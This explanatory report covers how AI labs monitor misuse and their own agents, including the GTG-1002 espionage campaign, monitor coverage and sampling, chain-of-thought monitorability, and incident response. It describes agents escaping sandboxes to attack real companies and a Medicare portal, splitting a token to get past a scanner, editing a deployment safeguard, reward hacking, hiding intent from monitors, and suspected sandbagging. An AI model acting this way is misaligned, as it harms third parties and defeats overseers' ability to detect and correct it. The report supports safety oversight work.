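In later investigations, Anthropic combined Clio with classifiers and hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. Researchers have also begun to test whether Clio protects privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from the kind of summaries Clio produces. Clio's designers had already acknowledged that they could not formally guarantee privacy, for example by setting a mathematical limit on what someone could learn about one user. They rely on several imperfect safeguards,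 and if one model misses a private detail, the next may miss it for the same reason.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent, and traced it to a group it named GTG-1002. It believed with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. The group had built software that broke each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to Claude. Its operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Each job looked harmless on its own, so checking requests individually would have revealed little. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but the company doesn't specify which system detected it.

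The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It found about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude also made things up, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

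By the time Anthropic published its account on 13 November, it had improved its cyber classifiers and was prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The next day it corrected the speed of the attack in its web summary from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The full report gives the lower rate, so a reader could notice the discrepancy, but only Anthropic had the logs to check which rate was right.

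Outsiders also couldn't identify the victims or check the 80 to 90% figure. Security researchers complained most about the lack of indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of an attacker's computers. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that the techniques were all standard. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without indicators, other organisations couldn't find out whether the same group had attacked them.

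Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. That answer is reasonable for those partners, but it doesn't help a chemical company without such an agreement. Klein conceded to CyberScoop that people had built the attack software, which was the hardest part, and that someone had to review Claude's findings before it moved to the next stage. He still thought the group had done work that would otherwise have taken about ten people.

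Klein linked the group to China partly because of its choice of targets and its similarities to earlier Chinese operations. The group also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could run their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Others suspected Anthropic of wanting attention. *Semafor* discussed this suspicion in *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* and warned that vague disclosures can make consumers sceptical.

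In June 2026, Guru and colleagues added technical detail, describing how Claude got in through a flaw in a public web server, collected access keys and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. They gave the group the maximum score of 100, even though it had used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Klein is one of the three authors, so their account isn't independent confirmation.

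### What the 2026 threat reports add

Anthropic's next major case collection, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), was more useful to outsiders. Published in September, it covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes indicators of compromise for several of them. One case concerns a Russian espionage group that redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to deliver malware. Microsoft had published a report on that method in July, so readers could compare the two companies' findings. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

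Several of the attackers used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys, switching between them to blend in with the owners' normal traffic. Members of another group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen keys make an account's history a less reliable way to judge it, because the history belongs to an honest customer. Banning the account also cuts off the victim.

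Attackers can also spread their work across companies. OpenAI's February threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers romance scams and covert influence campaigns, including one by a Chinese operator. In the post introducing the report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI notes that such people may use different AI models at different stages of their work. One lab might then see only a request to translate a few friendly messages, while another sees the request to invent their fictional sender.

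## How do labs watch the AI agents they use themselves?

When a lab's own engineers use an agent, their requests are usually honest, so monitors have to look for harm that nobody asked for. The engineer in the salary folder example only wanted a working invoice program, so a classifier that checked the request for bad intentions would have found nothing.

Internal agents can also do more damage than most customers' agents, because they have employees' credentials and access to the lab's own research code. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers how an agent could use that access to cause serious harm, for example by planting back doors in code, corrupting the training data of future models or deliberately doing poor safety research. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model wouldn't attempt any of this.

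Using a model internally before its release has a safety purpose, since a model may behave well in tests but badly in real work. Anthropic checks for this mainly with evidence from its own staff's early use of the model, but gathering that evidence exposes the lab's own systems to the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI added tests that a model must pass before staff may use it, followed by a period of restricted use.

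### Reviewing afterwards or blocking beforehand

A monitor can review an agent's actions afterward, or it can check each action before allowing it to run. If an agent opens a folder of salary data and the monitor reviews this ten minutes later, staff can revoke the agent's access and find out where the data went, but the agent has already read the salaries. A blocking monitor would check the command before the folder opened.

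Blocking each tool call until a monitor has checked it slows the agent down. If an agent makes 200 calls and each check takes three seconds, the run takes ten minutes longer. If the monitor also wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, about 63% of harmless runs will include at least one false stop. When the monitor reviews calls only after the run, false alarms waste a reviewer's time, but the agent can still finish its work.

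Blocking can also use far more computing than reviewing a finished run. If a run has 200 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, a monitor that reads the transcript once at the end processes 200,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything before each call processes about 20 million. A lab can reduce this by reusing earlier computations, choosing a smaller monitor or checking only risky commands, though the last two make it easier to miss something.

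Anthropic considers after-the-fact monitoring suitable when staff can undo the damage, or when the damage is small compared with the value of discovering the behaviour. It accepts that such monitoring is unsuitable for irreversible harm.

Anthropic also argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, which would give the monitor more chances. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and takes each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is:

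P(one attack) = n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, where it is about 37% for large n. So there is at least a 63% chance that the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice. At p = 1/n, that 63% consists of a 37% chance of no attack and a 26% chance of two or more, so if the model attacks at all, the chance of a second attack is only about 42%. The argument works for a model that attacks fairly often, but it is much weaker for one that almost never does.

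Labs can also combine the two approaches. OpenAI monitors customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with a system modelled on its internal monitor. It runs alongside the agent without holding up each command, and can pause or end a conversation when it detects something serious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that harmful actions can still occur before the monitor intervenes.

Anthropic started blocking more agent actions after its models broke into outside systems during tests. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that checks cyber evaluations for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking is sensible in evaluations because a false alarm interrupts a test run rather than an engineer's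 work.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI explained its approach in a March 2026 post, *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. "Misalignment" here means an agent does things its users or developers don't want. OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, along with many of its training runs. By September it had extended the monitoring to all uses of Astra that involve tools, including evaluations.

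The system card describes the monitor as a language model that reads the instructions, the chain of thought, the tool calls and their results. It sorts misbehaviour into 11 categories, up from six in earlier system cards, and rates its severity from 0 to 4.

Most of the misbehaviour is minor, such as an agent overstating its confidence or claiming success too readily. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking, disabling a monitoring system and uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Level 4 means the behaviour seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says the monitor has given this rating only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor.

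The system also gives each issue a priority. It pages the security team about the highest-priority issues, and staff can stop the agent's work. It raises less urgent flags for lower-priority issues.

To estimate how often Astra misbehaves, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from employees' Codex sessions. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce a new one, while another model simulated the tools. The monitor then rated the results.

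| Monitor's rating | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Level 3 | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Level 4 | None | None |

At Astra's rate, the monitor would raise about 7,400 minor flags for these tasks alone, so how much people have to read depends heavily on the threshold the lab sets. Astra had fewer flags in several categories, including deception, but more for searching for credentials.

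In one of the level 3 cases, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. In another, the user asked for an emergency change to be deployed from code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code, and Astra changed the deployment script to make an exception. The second case is harder to judge because the user had asked for the unreviewed code to go live but hadn't asked Astra to change the safeguard.

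The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real run from a pair, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra kept its advantage on the tasks where neither model showed such awareness. A bigger limitation is that all the counts come from the monitor, so a model whose misbehaviour is harder to detect will also look better behaved.

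### What a coverage figure leaves out

OpenAI's March post reported that under 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitor's coverage. At a company with ten million runs, 0.1% would be 10,000 unmonitored runs. These may well be riskier than a random selection, which wouldn't matter much, because runs tend to escape monitoring for a reason, such as someone using an unusual tool or a new experimental setup.

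The percentage also depends on what the lab counts as traffic. OpenAI's figure was for coding agents, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were in an evaluation. Runs that bypass the lab's standard agent software may be missing from both the total and the monitored share. An outsider comparing several labs, such as the four in METR's Frontier Risk Report, would have to ask each one what it counts.

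Coverage also doesn't measure recall, the share of bad runs that a monitor flags. A monitor that reads 99.9% of runs could still miss about 30% of the bad ones, and reading the remaining 0.1% would hardly change that.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, describes an agent at Anthropic that followed outdated instructions and started other agents with their permission checks switched off. No monitor covered these agents, and staff found out about them when one deleted a large number of computing jobs.

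Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The company has since added blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. When the report came out, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its frontier models. It also admitted that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Both labs had their most serious incidents of the summer during evaluations, which their internal monitoring covered less well than everyday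 coding.

### How Anthropic narrows millions of actions to fifty runs

According to its April report, Anthropic was then using two monitors, both based on its model Opus 4.6. The first read what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, but not the prompts it received. For most employees, it covered all output from the most common agent software and 5% of other output that showed signs of tool use.

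The second monitor also read the prompts. It covered everything that the first had flagged, plus a 25% sample of exchanges in which a common agent took an action. Later prompts usually repeat what the agent has already done, so the monitor could detect an action without reading the exchange in which it happened. If an agent does something wrong and nine more exchanges follow, the monitor has about a 94% chance of reading at least one of the ten, assuming independent sampling. For other internal traffic with signs of tool use, the sample was only 0.2%.

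A second stage then discarded 95% of the second monitor's flags and summarised the rest. In the end, researchers read about 50 runs a week.

When Anthropic tested the first monitor on artificial examples of an agent reasoning its way towards misconduct, it flagged 72% of them. It flagged 1.2% of real traffic. The second monitor flagged all five transcripts from an exercise in which employees staged misconduct. When Anthropic mixed these five into a day's traffic, the second stage passed four on to researchers. A sample of five is too small to establish much, since a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 99% could plausibly produce four out of five.

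In real use, Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to prioritise other dangers. So even a monitor that covers every transcript and flags every problem doesn't guarantee that anybody will read the right transcript.

Anthropic also knew of weaknesses that would let an agent avoid detection. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system found a strategy that the second monitor almost never caught. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to use such weaknesses because the model lacked information about them. It kept the details out of the public report so that future models wouldn't learn them from their training data, and acknowledged that its safeguards relied significantly on this secrecy. Secrecy is a reasonable short-term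 defence, but it becomes less reliable as models get better at finding weaknesses themselves.

### Reading the chain of thought

OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors read the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) shows why this helps. The researchers gave partly finished programs to a model in training and told it to make all the tests pass. Sometimes it cheated, for instance by making the computer skip the tests. It often stated this openly in its chain of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

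The researchers used GPT-4o, an older model, to monitor the training. It caught far more cheating when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions. This is probably because a deliberate flaw in 10,000 lines of code can look like an honest mistake unless the reasoning shows the intent.

The researchers then gave the model a lower reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. The model cheated somewhat less and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the model had learned to leave its intentions out of its chain of thought. The monitor read only the chain of thought, so one that also saw the model's actions might have caught more. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought in training.

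Following this advice can be difficult. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that several configuration errors had caused it to train on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, partly to prevent this. When it later added blocking classifiers to high-risk training environments, it had to modify them so that the model wouldn't learn to evade them.

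### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI next tried to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour that people care about. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent, since a better monitor may understand reasoning that a weaker one doesn't.

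The researchers built three kinds of evaluation, 13 in total, with 24 environments. In an intervention evaluation, they change something, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. In a process evaluation, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took on a task with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires a certain theorem. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor has to predict whether the model did something the researchers can measure directly, such as cheating on a coding task.

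They score the monitor with a metric called g-mean², which is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the recall. The true-negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. The researchers multiply the two rates, and some simple examples show why.

| Monitor | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | g-mean² |
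|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Flags half of all cases at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Flags most bad cases and few harmless ones | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The metric is useful for comparing models, but a lab can't work out from it how many false alarms to expect. The last monitor in the table has a respectable score, but it would flag more than 10,000 harmless tasks in a set the size of OpenAI's Codex simulation.

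OpenAI's results in December 2025 were mostly encouraging. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Asking a model a follow-up question about what it had done also helped, mainly because the new chain of thought revealed more than the answer did. Monitorability didn't fall much over two large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI cautioned that two runs were not many and that much larger ones might have a different effect.

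A lab can sometimes make an agent easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. In OpenAI's experiments, this led to a small loss in ability and a larger increase in computing, which the researchers called a monitorability tax. They trained each model only once and measured ability on mathematics, science and coding, so the size of the tax in other work is uncertain.

### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

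Nine months later, OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. At most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that read everything usually did worse too. A monitor that saw only the actions and answers did better, but OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to flaws in the evaluations.

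Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter, sometimes empty, chains of thought. When it reasoned for longer, the difference largely disappeared in several environments but remained in two others. In those two, Astra's answers changed when the researchers intervened, but its chain of thought gave a plausible reason unrelated to the intervention. That reasoning would mislead a reader about why the model answered as it did.

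Astra also relies less on written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning before it answered, it could still do many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that models may now manage tasks about ten times longer than before without a chain of thought. Even an excellent chain-of-thought monitor can't help if a model can do a harmful task without writing out its reasoning.

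OpenAI found that Astra had become much better at controlling what its chain of thought contains, and that this ability grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't think it caused this by training Astra against a monitor, which is the explanation the March 2025 experiment suggests. It was fairly confident that it hadn't significantly graded the chain of thought directly, and it was still investigating the cause. If OpenAI is right, avoiding that kind of training is not enough to keep a model's reasoning readable.

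### How much to rely on readable reasoning

Researchers disagree about how worried to be. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile". In December 2025 OpenAI still hoped to find out whether such monitoring could be a "load-bearing" part of controlling future systems. With Astra, it described the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

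OpenAI has some evidence for this view. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in the Codex simulation. A monitor can flag many kinds of severe misbehaviour, such as destroying data, from the actions alone. Astra mostly evaded monitors when researchers told it to, and OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. A harmful task that requires long reasoning should therefore still leave readable evidence.

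The argument is weakest for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. If an agent does poor safety research, its actions look the same whether it failed or didn't try, so its chain of thought may be the only evidence. The newsletter Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and is "very worried" that Astra is already sandbagging on safety tasks it doesn't like. Williams's job gives him a better view of the problem than most people have, though his worry isn't proof. In April, Anthropic judged that its monitoring would likely expose most serious misconduct by internal agents, but it also made an exception for sandbagging.

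Relying on a model's good behaviour is also somewhat circular, because the evidence for it comes partly from monitors and evaluations that have found few problems, and both become less informative if the model's reasoning is hard to read. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found references to being tested in the model's reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

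Other critics are more concerned about future models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says it is very likely that within a year the chain of thought won't do the job labs now give it. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes fears about Astra's looped design, in which the model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

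A standard would help labs that accept a slower or more expensive model to keep its reasoning readable, since they may otherwise lose business to labs that don't. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well. Outsiders could hold OpenAI to this promise only if it published the limit and its measurements of monitorability. OpenAI is also investigating alternatives, such as monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words.

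## Why does responding to a misbehaving model depend on records?

After a monitor flags the agent that opened the salary folder, staff still have to stop the agent, find out where the salary data went and prevent similar incidents. They may have to do this months later if nobody read the flag at the time.

### The steps of a response

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a lab should respond when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. It draws on computer security and divides the response into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a similar sequence, also based on NIST's guidance. The response can be broken down further into eight steps, which often overlap.

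| Step | Record it needs | What the lab must do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Transcripts or system logs that somebody reads | Wait for a victim or journalist to complain |
| Judge severity | Tool results, and permissions at the time | Assume the worst or guess |
| Contain | List of running agents and their credentials | Stop every agent |
| Find everyone affected | Network logs and transcripts of similar runs | Warn everybody or nobody |
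| Find the cause | Full transcript, model version, change log | Try to reproduce the behaviour from scratch |
| Correct or withdraw the model | Saved earlier versions, with dates | Withdraw the model or retrain it blindly |
| Notify | Timeline and list of what the agent accessed | Send a vague warning |
| Confirm the fix | The original runs, to replay | Rely on new tests and wait |

To judge severity, O'Brien and colleagues separate real incidents from false alarms and from approved activity that looks bad, such as a planned security test or a salary folder search that an engineer had allowed.

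To contain a misbehaving agent, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic and freezing its queued tasks. It also recommends preserving the agent's logs and memory and copying its temporary computer, which staff should do before switching the machine off. *AIR* (2026) builds detection, containment and recovery into the agent's operating loop. That could save minutes when an agent makes a mistake, but it seems a poor defence against an agent that is working around its controls.

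A provider can correct a model by going back to an earlier version known to be safe, a measure listed in the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Anthropic did something like this in February 2026, while training Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, a sign that it was learning to satisfy its training process instead of doing the work. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the model learned the habit. To do this, it needed both the saved copy and enough of the model's output to tell when the habit began.

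O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a lab contact safety-critical customers first, and also alert other labs if their models could have the same fault. A lab can contact those customers quickly only if it has already recorded which ones are safety-critical.

### Can a lab respond without records?

When a released model's faults are visible to the public, a lab can learn of them from a newspaper article and shut the model down. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic posts, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) argues that labs need continuous logging and monitoring to support any correction of a released model, which is too strong if taken literally.

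O'Brien and colleagues cite both cases and point out that neither model had been available long enough for many people to depend on it. Shutting down a widely used model could break other companies' products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They therefore describe a range of measures. A lab can block certain users, limit how often people can use the model, remove a feature, forbid a particular use or shut the model down, which requires the least information about what went wrong.

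Suppose a lab runs 10,000 agents and the fault lies in a search tool that only 40 of them use. If the lab has a record of which agents used the tool, it can stop those 40. Otherwise it has to stop all 10,000 or risk leaving some of the 40 running.

A lab should sometimes shut a model down before it knows why the model is misbehaving. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a model starts giving customers answers unrelated to their questions at one in the morning. When customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off all but a few essential users. Staff ask some customers about the odd requests, learn that they never sent them, and conclude that there has been a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down without further approval. Staff later find through testing that the model itself was hijacking users'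 requests to get more computing power.

The shutdown in this story is sensible even though nobody yet knows who the hacker is. But it doesn't help anyone whose data has already leaked, and the lab still doesn't know when it can safely restart. Helping those people and deciding when to restart both require records, though not necessarily the lab's own. Hugging Face, for example, worked out much of what had happened to it from its own logs.

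Records are not enough if staff don't act on them. O'Brien and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which staff see so many false alarms that they stop treating alerts as emergencies. They suggest grading alerts from gentle to "code red". According to a letter to Anthropic from Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack acknowledges that an internal team saw agents communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it.

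### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described problems with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

In one test the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but the public project's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its work to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. The leak was a useful training method and did little harm. If the model had posted a stolen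 password, OpenAI could not have undone that leak either.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model wrote in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A monitor that checked each action separately might have allowed every step.

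OpenAI paused use of the model, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs, and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. The low rating makes sense if it measures actual harm, but a lab deciding whether to restart should probably care more about what the command would have done.

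The replay was also imperfect, because the model didn't always repeat its bad behaviour and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every situation exactly. But it is better evidence than newly invented tests, since the old tests had missed these problems. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It gave no dates for the incidents or the pause, so outsiders can't calculate how quickly it reacted.

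### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic started reviewing its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It found signs of internet access and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April.

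All three happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and asked them to break into a fictional system to find a hidden piece of text. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the model's fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to go further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

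Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. Without Anthropic's transcripts, the two companies might never have found out. Anthropic also had to have kept the transcripts for about three months, much longer than the 30 days it normally keeps customers' records.

The transcripts had existed since April, but nobody had read the relevant ones. Anthropic conceded that real-time monitoring, or a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs, could have exposed the problem earlier. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers to him suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether the company could confirm that there were only three.

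The first search missed one of the four incidents because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across this set in August while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident in it, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of internal work. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

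The saved transcripts also changed Anthropic's view of the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. Researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed its behavior until that evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most of the restarted runs.

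Anthropic also used the transcripts to test its monitors. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Newer monitors that review the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. A lab could therefore have a monitor review its records and still miss an incident.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Before resuming external evaluations, it asked its partners to check that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation, state in the prompt what the model may attack, and monitor runs in real time.

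### The Medicare portal in Australia

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI told the government by email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

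An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI found the breach on 11 August during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It told the government on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

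OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A lab needs some time to avoid sending victims false information, but it can warn them before its investigation is complete. OpenAI later agreed that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

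The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which agency staff checked once a day. They opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email. A direct call from OpenAI to a senior official would probably have saved most of that time.

### How to measure a response

Time to detect runs from the start of the harmful activity until the lab recognises it. Time to contain runs from that recognition until the lab has stopped further harm, and time to notify runs from the same point until it tells the people affected. In the Medicare case, the delay that angered Albanese combines two of these:

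time to detect + time to notify = 54 days + 30 days = 84 days

The usual figure of 84 days appears to mix American and Australian dates. In Australian time, the agent got in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, and the email arrived just under 83 days later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September.

| Incident | Time to detect | Time to contain | Time to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest July disclosure | About 3 months | Evaluations stopped on first signs of internet access | 3 days |
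| Medicare portal | 54 days | Agent kept no lasting access | 30 days |

Containment is the hardest to measure because in both cases the harmful runs ended before the lab noticed them. PyPI's security systems, not Anthropic, removed the malicious package after about an hour. In Australia, the agent had already left, but agency staff couldn't start repairing the weakness it had used until they read the email.

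These measures can also make a careful lab look bad. When Anthropic found the incident from January, its average time to detect rose, although it was searching more thoroughly than before. A lab that never searched its old transcripts would have no such incident to report. So labs should report how much they searched, and how far back, alongside these figures.

OpenAI has since set itself much shorter targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring system should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good rule because it doesn't require tired staff to prove an attack before they act. But the two limits together still let an agent keep acting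 for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble, about as long as the malicious package was on PyPI.

Early results are better than the targets. In September a model in training exploited a mistake in the network's DNS settings, which translate website names into addresses, and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to sources, OpenAI noticed the original attack only well after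 it had been contained.

### Safety cases for training

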